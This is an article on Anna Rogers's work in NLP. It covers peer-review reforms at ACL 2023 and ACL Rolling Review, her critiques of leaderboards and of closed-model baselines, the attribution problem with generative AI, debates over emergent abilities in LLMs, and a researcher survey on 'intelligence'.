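The chairs instead asked authors and reviewers to choose keywords for three things: the research area, the type of contribution (such as an experiment, a dataset or a survey) and any languages studied other than English. A program then looked for the assignment with the most matches, giving priority to reviewers who matched in more than one way. It used similarity scores only as a last resort, for about 1% of reviews. About 83% of reviews had a match by area and 85% by contribution. For papers on other languages, the program found a reviewer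 who knew at least one of the languages in 64% of cases.

Unusual kinds of paper did well that year. The average acceptance rate, including *Findings*, was 46.9%. These are the rates for some of the types, and a paper could have more than one:

| Type of contribution | Share of submissions (%) | Acceptance rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering experiment | 61.5 | 46.7 |
| Dataset or other resource | 19.0 | 49.3 |
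| Efficiency | 9.6 | 50.3 |
| Theory | 3.8 | 56.9 |
| Position paper | 2.6 | 53.5 |
| Reproduction of earlier work | 2.1 | 66.3 |
| Survey | 1.6 | 44.4 |

This is encouraging, but the chairs had no comparison group, so they could not tell how much was due to the matching. They found a more direct effect, but it was small. Reviewers whose interests matched the type of contribution had 1.18 times the odds of joining the discussion or revising their review. Matching by area or language had no significant effect on those odds.

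The chairs also replaced the overall score with two scores, Soundness and Excitement. They wanted to accept every sound paper, at least to *Findings*, and keep the main program for the most exciting ones. Authors could then use their reply to correct a reviewer's errors about soundness instead of trying to change the reviewer's taste.

The new scores did not make reviewers more consistent. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, was 0.32 for Soundness and 0.31 for Excitement, compared with 0.32 and 0.35 for the single scores at two earlier conferences.

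The chairs still called the experiment a success. When they reduced the scores to yes or no, reviewers agreed on the soundness of 77% of accepted papers but on the excitement of only 37%. This comparison is too favourable to soundness, because chairs rarely accept papers that reviewers consider unsound, so most accepted papers have good soundness scores from everyone. Among rejected papers, reviewers agreed less often on soundness (37%) than on excitement (50%).

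A third change let authors report specific problems with a review to the area chair, who oversees a group of papers. Authors reported 12.9% of reviews. The most common complaint, about 5.4% of all reviews, was that the reviewer used shortcuts such as "not novel", "too simple" and "not SOTA". In another 4.3%, the reviewer seemed to lack expertise, and 1.7% were rude or unprofessional.

These figures partly reflect authors' disappointment. In 95% of the reported reviews, at least one of the two main scores was 3 or lower out of 5, and reviewers who took part more actively received more complaints, other things being equal. Most of the reports were spread across many reviewers rather than caused by a few bad ones. Of the 1,311 reviewers whom authors reported, 1,060 had one complaint, 201 had two, and 50 had more.

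Several problems remained. Area chairs recorded dealing with complaints in only about 31% of the submissions that had them, though some of their work may have gone unrecorded because the software was clumsy. They opened discussions on 2,901 papers, but no reviewer replied in more than a quarter of these. Short papers still did worse, with 16.5% reaching the main program against 23.5% of long ones, even though the chairs had warned reviewers about this and set separate quotas. In the exit survey, 13.4% of reviewers said they would probably never have time for training in any form.

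Anonymity was also imperfect. The odds of a higher Soundness score were 1.75 times as great when a reviewer had seen the paper online under its authors' names before the anonymity period, and 1.59 times as great when reviewers only thought they might know the authors. The first result could arise because better papers are more likely to appear online early, but the chairs concluded that social bias played some part. Another possible explanation is that reviewers who can guess the authors work on similar topics and like the paper for that reason.

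At the time, the ACL banned authors from posting such preprints from one month before the deadline. The chairs thought the ban helped, because only 13.8% of submissions had one. The ACL has since dropped the ban.

### The Responsible NLP Checklist and negative results

Rogers also contributed to the Responsible NLP Checklist, a form on which authors state, for example, whether they discussed their work's limitations and risks, reported the computing power they used, and obtained consent from the people they studied. Earlier conferences had shown the answers only to reviewers. ACL 2023 published them with each accepted paper, to give authors a stronger reason to answer carefully, and added a question about AI writing tools. About 7% of submissions reported using such tools, and these submissions had a slightly lower acceptance rate (41% against 47%).

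Some authors called one checklist question, whether the abstract accurately summarized the paper, meaningless bureaucracy. Everyone should answer yes, and the chairs had included it to catch people who filled in the checklist carelessly. The 2.2% of submissions without a "yes" had an acceptance rate of 22%, against 47% for the rest. The chairs took this as a sign that authors who are careless with the checklist are careless elsewhere too. The checklist may therefore help to identify weak papers, but these figures do not show that filling it in makes a paper better. Of the reviewers surveyed, 67% found the checklist somewhat useful, 18% very useful and 14% not useful.

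With João Sedoc and Anna Rumshisky, Rogers also founded the workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, which gives failed experiments a place to appear despite the bias against them. If a promising method does not work, other researchers need to know before they spend months on it. But a workshop has the same weakness that Rogers and Augenstein saw in *Findings*. Reviewers may use a separate, less prestigious outlet as an excuse to keep such papers out of the main program. The ACL Rolling Review reviewer guidelines, with Rogers as lead author, now warn against rejecting a paper because its results are negative.

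The guidelines also still include her argument about SOTA. EMNLP 2020 published a list of eight bad reasons for rejecting a paper. ACL 2023 extended the list to 14 reasons, and ACL Rolling Review extended it to 16, including a demand for comparison with a closed model.

### ACL Rolling Review and its rules

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) separates reviewing from acceptance. Authors submit a paper in one of several cycles a year and receive three reviews and an area chair's summary. They can then send the paper and its reviews to a conference, where senior chairs decide whether to accept it.

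Rogers and her fellow chairs had criticized this arrangement in 2023, when ACL took papers both directly and through ARR. Papers submitted through ARR usually already had good reviews, and 42% of them reached the main program, compared with 21% of direct submissions. But the senior chairs gave no reasons for their decisions, so authors rejected despite high scores didn't know what to improve. The chairs warned that this would get worse if most papers came through ARR. The ACL's main conferences nevertheless agreed to take papers only through ARR in 2024.

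Rogers became an editor-in-chief of ACL Rolling Review (ARR) in March 2024, and its *ARR Team* page still listed her as one of twelve in September 2026. The editors-in-chief take turns running the review cycles. According to the *ARR Area Chair Guidelines*, she wrote a major update of the instructions for area chairs in October 2024.

Submissions have grown very rapidly during her time as editor. ACL Rolling Review (2024) reported close to 10,000 submissions over four cycles, or about 2,500 per cycle. A year later, its *Call for Nominations of ARR co-Editors-in-Chief* (2025) reported more than 7,000 in each of two recent cycles.

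Some of the later rules come from ACL 2023. Since October 2024, authors have been able to report problems with reviews. Since February 2025, reviewers have scored papers for soundness and excitement, but they also give an overall score, which Rogers and Augenstein had wanted to abolish. In May 2025, the ACL introduced awards for excellent reviewers and chairs, who receive public recognition and may win free online attendance at a conference.

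Penalties for "highly irresponsible" reviewers began at the same time. Reviewers who turn in extremely short, unprofessional or AI-generated reviews may be barred from submitting papers in the next cycle or sending them to the upcoming conference.

ACL Rolling Review has also made reviewing a duty. From July 2025, it required all authors to confirm that they could review or to request an exemption with a valid reason. In January 2026, it announced stricter enforcement. It would reject papers without review if their authors had not registered as reviewers or area chairs, and late reviewers might lose access to the reviews of their own papers. For the May 2026 cycle, it required authors to review more because submissions had risen substantially again. Its editors are still working out the details of a newer set of rules, the *ACL sustainable reviewing policy*.

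The case for compulsory reviewing rests largely on the number of reviews needed. If a conference accepts 20% of papers and each paper needs three reviews, reviewers must write 15 reviews for every paper published, three for that paper and 12 for the four rejected. Volunteers were not sharing this work evenly. At ACL 2023, 3,881 authors but only 1,271 reviewers gave their country as China, partly because the chairs had started recruiting from earlier conferences' lists.

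But authors are not always good reviewers. In LMU's *Comment 149*, written before these rules, an anonymous researcher argued that many authors are capable experimenters who know too little about earlier work. Such reviewers care most about small advances made in the last six months, so requiring more of them to review could encourage the habit that Rogers criticized in 2020. ARR's rule that each paper should have at least one reviewer who is not a student is a partial safeguard. Inexperienced reviewers at ACL 2023 also received no more complaints than experienced ones, which gives some reassurance, though many reviewers may not have kept their records of experience up to date.

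Penalties are harder to defend on the evidence. The ACL 2023 report had warned that they make people concentrate on avoiding punishment instead of writing good reviews, and had found few repeat offenders. They can also hurt co-authors who did nothing wrong. ARR replies that more and more reviewers disappear without warning or submit unacceptable reviews, which leaves other volunteers to do their work. It limits the penalty to extreme cases that chairs report, and its editors and the conference's program chairs make the decision, so an author's complaint is not enough. These limits reasonably protect reviewers from unfair accusations, but the threat of a penalty will do little to improve a merely mediocre review.

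It is uncertain whether reviews have become worse overall. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) notes that qualified reviewers are scarce and some people misuse language models, but also that conferences have improved their procedures and each round of reviewing adds to the pool of experts.

The number of submissions is clearly straining peer review. In *What is the purpose of ACL conferences*, Reiter (2026) expects ARR to collapse unless it changes. He thinks reforms would work much better if they started from a clear idea of what the conferences are for. Rogers and Augenstein made a similar request in 2020, asking each conference to announce its priorities before authors submitted papers.

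## Hacking Semantics and the arguments about closed models and emergence

Rogers argued against "reject if not SOTA" on her blog, Hacking Semantics. On her page *Outreach activities*, she lists the blog's subjects as computational linguistics, cognition, AI and NLP. She writes mainly for other researchers, but some posts have reached a wider audience. The programmer Simon Willison quoted her proposed rule on closed models on his link blog, in *3rd April 2023* (2023). In posts from 2019, 2022 and 2023, she argued that nobody can interpret a model's results properly without knowing what data and computing power went into it.

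### Leaderboards and budgets

"How the Transformers Broke NLP Leaderboards" (2019) drew together several online discussions about the very large models that had begun to dominate the field. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their score on a benchmark. *Current Issues with Transfer Learning in NLP* (2019) summarizes Rogers's objection that the ranking takes no account of the data, computing power or training time behind each score. Since more data and computing power tend to raise scores, a team can reach the top by using more of them, whether or not it has a better idea. Rogers concluded that a record set this way is not research news.

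For example, XLNet, a rival to BERT, cost an estimated $250,000 to train and improved on BERT by only 1% to 2% on several datasets. One proposed remedy was to plot each system's accuracy against the computing power it uses. Such a plot would reveal when a system is nearly as accurate as another that uses far more computing power, but it would not produce a single winner and would still not show differences in training data.

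Many experts agreed with Rogers, according to TOPBOTS, a site that covers AI research. Sebastian Ruder, then at DeepMind, was more positive, and thought large models helped expose the fundamental limits of current methods. The two views are compatible, since a model can be worth studying even if its rank means little. But Rogers's conclusion was too sweeping in one respect, because in 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that performance improves in a regular way with model size, data and computing power. That finding shaped the next several years of research.

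### The attribution problem

Companies have trained generative models on the work of writers, artists and programmers without their consent. Rogers's *The Attribution Problem with Generative AI* (2022) responds to a common defence of this practice, which compares a model to a search engine. According to this defence, people look for inspiration in other people's work, and a model only makes the search more convenient.

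A search engine shows where each result comes from, so users can judge and credit the source. A generative model usually supplies only the text or image. Rogers argues that its users cannot claim full credit for the result, because they don't know how much of it is someone else's.

Originality is a separate matter. If Rogers wrote a post and then found that someone had already published identical text, the post would still be her own work. If GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had generated the same text for her, she could say only that she had read it and agreed with it.

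People also absorb influences that they later forget. Rogers accepts this, but says they generally remember the important ones, and that they know when others expect them to give credit. She considers several other objections:

- Models are creative enough not to need sources. Rogers gives most of the credit for a picture of an avocado-shaped chair to the person who thought of asking for one. The model combined things it had learned separately, much as it might produce "John had a tea" after learning "John had a coffee" and "Mary had a tea". Nobody can tell how original an output is without checking the training data.
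- Developers could add references. Rogers put together a paragraph on Transformers from sentences in three research papers. It looks like a usable draft until she adds a link after each sentence, which makes it obvious that other people wrote it.
- The printing press put calligraphers out of work too. But it did not run on the calligraphers' own work, taken without their consent.

She also doubts that royalties would solve the problem, because only 13,400 of the 7 million artists on Spotify made $50,000 in 2020. But that figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since many of the 7 million may have been hobbyists.

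Her reply to the search-engine comparison is convincing, but it does not settle whether the training is lawful. Chatbots that search the web can now link to the pages they find, which helps users check facts, but these links do not show which training texts influenced the wording. Her PlagAIrism project addresses that problem.

### Closed models as baselines

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with almost no technical details, and reviewers were likely to start asking authors to compare their systems with it. In *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (2023), written with feedback from nine other researchers, Rogers proposed a rule for reviewers: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline."

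A baseline is an existing system that a new one has to beat. Rogers counts a model as open if anyone can download it, run it offline and share it, and if its developers document the training data for each version. She calls it reasonably reproducible if they have published enough for someone with the necessary computers to rebuild it. BLOOM qualifies, although rebuilding it would take a supercomputer.

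Suppose a researcher has a new method and wants to show that it beats GPT-4. Rogers says the researcher would need to know three things:

1. that GPT-4 does not already use the same method;
2. that the difference in scores comes from the method, and not from model size, training data or a lucky random start;
3. that neither system saw the test questions in training.

OpenAI had not published enough to establish any of them. GPT-4's score shows only that some combination of methods and data can reach it. The company could also change the model at any time, so another researcher might not get the same result.

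New benchmarks have a similar problem, because a developer may keep the questions that researchers send to its model and train the next version on them. OpenAI stopped training on API data by default in March 2023, but it could already have used anything sent earlier. A team cannot protect a public benchmark just by being careful, since any other user could expose it.

There is a good case for studying closed models anyway. Millions of people use them, so testing only open models could miss the harms most people face. Closed models have also usually been the most capable, and a limit found in a weaker open model may not apply to them. Useful research also does not always require access to a model's internals. An experimenter can change one detail of a prompt at random, measure the effect many times, and learn something about how the model behaved on that date.

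Rogers partly agrees, calling independent analysis of commercial systems "strictly necessary", but she worries that companies will patch the specific failures researchers report without fixing the cause. She therefore recommends studying questions that are harder to address with a patch, such as whether users check a chatbot's answers or whether a system works equally well for different groups.

Her rule is easier to defend than the post's broader statement that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied". The rule only stops reviewers from demanding comparisons with closed models, which authors can still make. Her definition of "open" is strict enough to exclude the many models whose developers publish the weights but not the training data. By 2024 she was recommending some of these, including Meta's LLaMA, and advising researchers to use the most transparent model that suits their question.

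### Five claims about large language models

That advice comes from Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They begin by defining a large language model (LLM), since researchers, journalists and legislators used the term without agreeing on its meaning. Under their definition, an LLM:

1. models text and can generate it from a given context;
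2. has been trained on a large amount of text, which they set at a billion tokens or more for English;
3. serves as a basis for other tasks, through fine-tuning or prompting.

In Rogers and Luccioni's definition of a large language model, "large" refers to the amount of training data rather than the size of the model. BERT and the much smaller TinyBERT both qualify. Even a table of word-sequence counts qualifies if it comes from enough text. Word vectors do not, because they cannot generate text by themselves. Rogers and Luccioni admit that the data threshold is arbitrary and invite others to adapt it.

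They then examine five common claims, which they consider incomplete rather than entirely false:

- LLMs are robust. Unfamiliar input no longer breaks them completely, but small changes in a prompt's wording can still change the answer.
- LLMs are state of the art. This may not hold when a model sees only a few examples of a task: GPT-3 scored 71.8 on the SuperGLUE benchmark this way, against 84.6 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa.
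- Scale is all that matters. Developers usually increased the amount of training data along with model size, and often improved its quality, so the separate effects are hard to tell apart.
- LLMs are a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the printing press. In 2024 they were not yet in wide use across the economy, and it was too early to judge their wider effects.
- LLMs have emergent properties. Researchers use the term in several incompatible ways.

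### What "emergent" means

Rogers had already spoken on emergence at a Copenhagen conference in November 2023 and at EMNLP in Singapore that December. The Copenhagen abstract, *A sanity check on emergent properties*, notes that people sometimes consider such properties dangerous enough to pose an existential risk to humanity. The 2024 paper covers only whether the properties exist, not the risks of LLMs.

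Some researchers call a property emergent if a model learned it from its training data. Rogers and Luccioni see no need for a special term, because "learned" would do.

The best-known definition comes from Jason Wei and colleagues, who in 2022 called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Rogers (2023), in the slides for *A Sanity Check on Emergent Properties*, cites Wei's count of 137 such abilities. One was measured by a test on Swahili and English proverbs, on which Google's LaMDA did well only at its largest size, 137 billion parameters. But the training data may have contained Swahili proverbs and their translations, and a larger model can retain more of its training data, so it might do better for that reason alone. Other researchers had taught smaller models to learn from a few examples, supposedly an ability of large ones. The small models needed extra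 help, but so did the large ones, whose users often chose prompts by trying them on additional data.

Other researchers add that an emergent ability must appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰:

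| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily on single digits, but a test that accepts only perfect answers shows almost no improvement and then a rapid rise. As Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* explains, such a test treats an answer off by one digit as no better than one off by a billion. Rogers and Luccioni add that there were too few intermediate-sized models to establish a sudden jump. They expect the curve would look smooth with more sizes between 13 billion and 150 billion parameters.

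Wei replied that strict scoring is often what matters in practice. He also pointed out that developers could predict some results from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power, but could not predict others even from models half the size.

Rogers and Luccioni answer that much simpler neural networks show the same jumps under strict scoring, so the jumps are not unique to LLMs. They also consider Wei's comparison unfair. The successful long-range prediction came from OpenAI's work on GPT-4, where the developers had chosen the test in advance and worked to make the results predictable. Nobody had done this for the tests that proved unpredictable.

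Their explanation of the jumps is better, but Wei's practical point still holds. A program that adds correctly 90% of the time is useful, unlike one that does so 0.1% of the time. Anyone deciding when to rely on a model needs to know when it will become accurate enough to be useful, even if its underlying progress is smooth.

This leaves the idea that a model can do something it was not explicitly trained to do. Rogers and Luccioni distinguish two versions. In one, an ability counts as emergent if the developers did not know that the training data covered it. For example, ChatGPT could produce plausible chess moves, though many were illegal, and this surprised people who thought of it as a program for language. But the web contains many records of chess games. Rogers and Luccioni write that, by this standard, training an LLM is a very expensive way to find out what is on the web.

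In the other, more interesting version of emergence, a model has an ability that nothing in its training data supports. To prove this, a researcher would have to search the training data, which is impossible when a company keeps it secret. Even with open data, researchers in 2024 had no good method for finding relevant evidence beyond close copies. Writing new test questions does not solve the problem, because they may resemble something the model has seen. In three popular question-answering datasets, about 30% of the test questions had near-duplicates in the training portion.

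Rogers and Luccioni therefore conclude that nobody has shown any ability to arise without supporting training data, though they do not claim to have proved that it cannot happen. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) offer a more specific explanation, that most supposed emergent abilities come from a model's capacity to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

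The conclusion depends on which training texts count as support for an ability. In her slides, Rogers asks what the training data would have to lack for translation into French to be emergent: translated texts, bilingual word lists, or any French at all. If every loosely related text counts as support, no ability could qualify as emergent, and the claim would be impossible to refute. The claim is much easier to test if only close copies count.

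### Evidence since 2024

Researchers can now check models' responses for copied training text far more easily than in 2024. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, matches phrases in a response from one of the institute's open models to identical text among trillions of tokens of training data, within seconds. But it does not detect paraphrases, and it has the same limit as the ROOTS Search Tool in tracing causes, so the larger problem of method remains.

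The paper's doubts about the general-purpose status of LLMs have held up less well. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% daily. These figures cover all kinds of AI, but they are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of LLMs as auxiliary tools with little use in most of the economy. The paper said it was too early to tell, but the evidence on adoption is now fairly clear.

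The evidence for their view of data is mixed. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a result that could suggest that better data drove most AI progress between 2019 and 2024, which would support their suspicion that scale received too much credit. However, the essay warns against that reading, because improvements in model design made it possible to use much more computing power.

Rogers and Luccioni also wrote that computation can take LLMs only "as far as the data goes". They argued that LLMs, unlike programs for chess and Go, have to get new knowledge from sources that people created. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's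 model. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day, according to its *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge describing how he guided the approach until Claude got ahead of him near the end. The proof could not have been in Claude's training data, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before.

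Taken literally, then, the statement was wrong, and their contrast with chess helps explain why. A chess program can learn from games against itself because the rules determine who won. In mathematics, a proof checker can similarly test whether a model's argument works without a human-written answer. The limit may still apply in fields where no such check exists.

The proof does not settle the argument about emergence, because whether it counts as emergent depends on the definition, which was Rogers and Luccioni's main point. Claude's training data surely included a great deal of mathematics, so it supported the ability to prove theorems even though it did not contain this theorem's proof.

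### Do researchers consider LLMs intelligent?

"Intelligence" is another term that researchers seldom define. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), Højer, Jakobsen, Rogers and colleagues asked researchers what they meant by it. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the team collected 303 complete responses from researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience, linguistics and other fields. Another 86 people started the survey but did not finish, many of them stopping after the background questions. The team suspects that these people found intelligence hard to define even when given a list of criteria.

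Those who did finish largely agreed on three criteria. Many also thought that current systems lacked them:

| Criterion | Important for intelligence (%) | Lacking in current LLMs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86 | 54 |
| Adaptability | 83 | 55 |
| Reasoning | 83 | 59 |

Only 29% of respondents agreed that current LLM-based systems were intelligent, and about 40% expected future systems based on similar technology to be. When respondents chose from a list of living things and machines, LLMs came between ants and amoebas. About 56% of students called current systems intelligent, compared with about 23% of senior researchers. Most respondents (62%) thought no adequate test of intelligence existed.

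Only 16.2% of respondents said that creating intelligent technology was one of their research goals, and they were more likely than others to consider current systems intelligent. The survey cannot show whether working towards intelligent machines makes people more willing to see intelligence in current systems, or whether people who already see it are more drawn to the work.

The team recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and its own contacts, and most were academics in north-western Europe and North America. People with a special interest in intelligence were probably more likely to reply. The answers concern systems from early 2025 and earlier, so they do not show what researchers think of the much stronger models available now.
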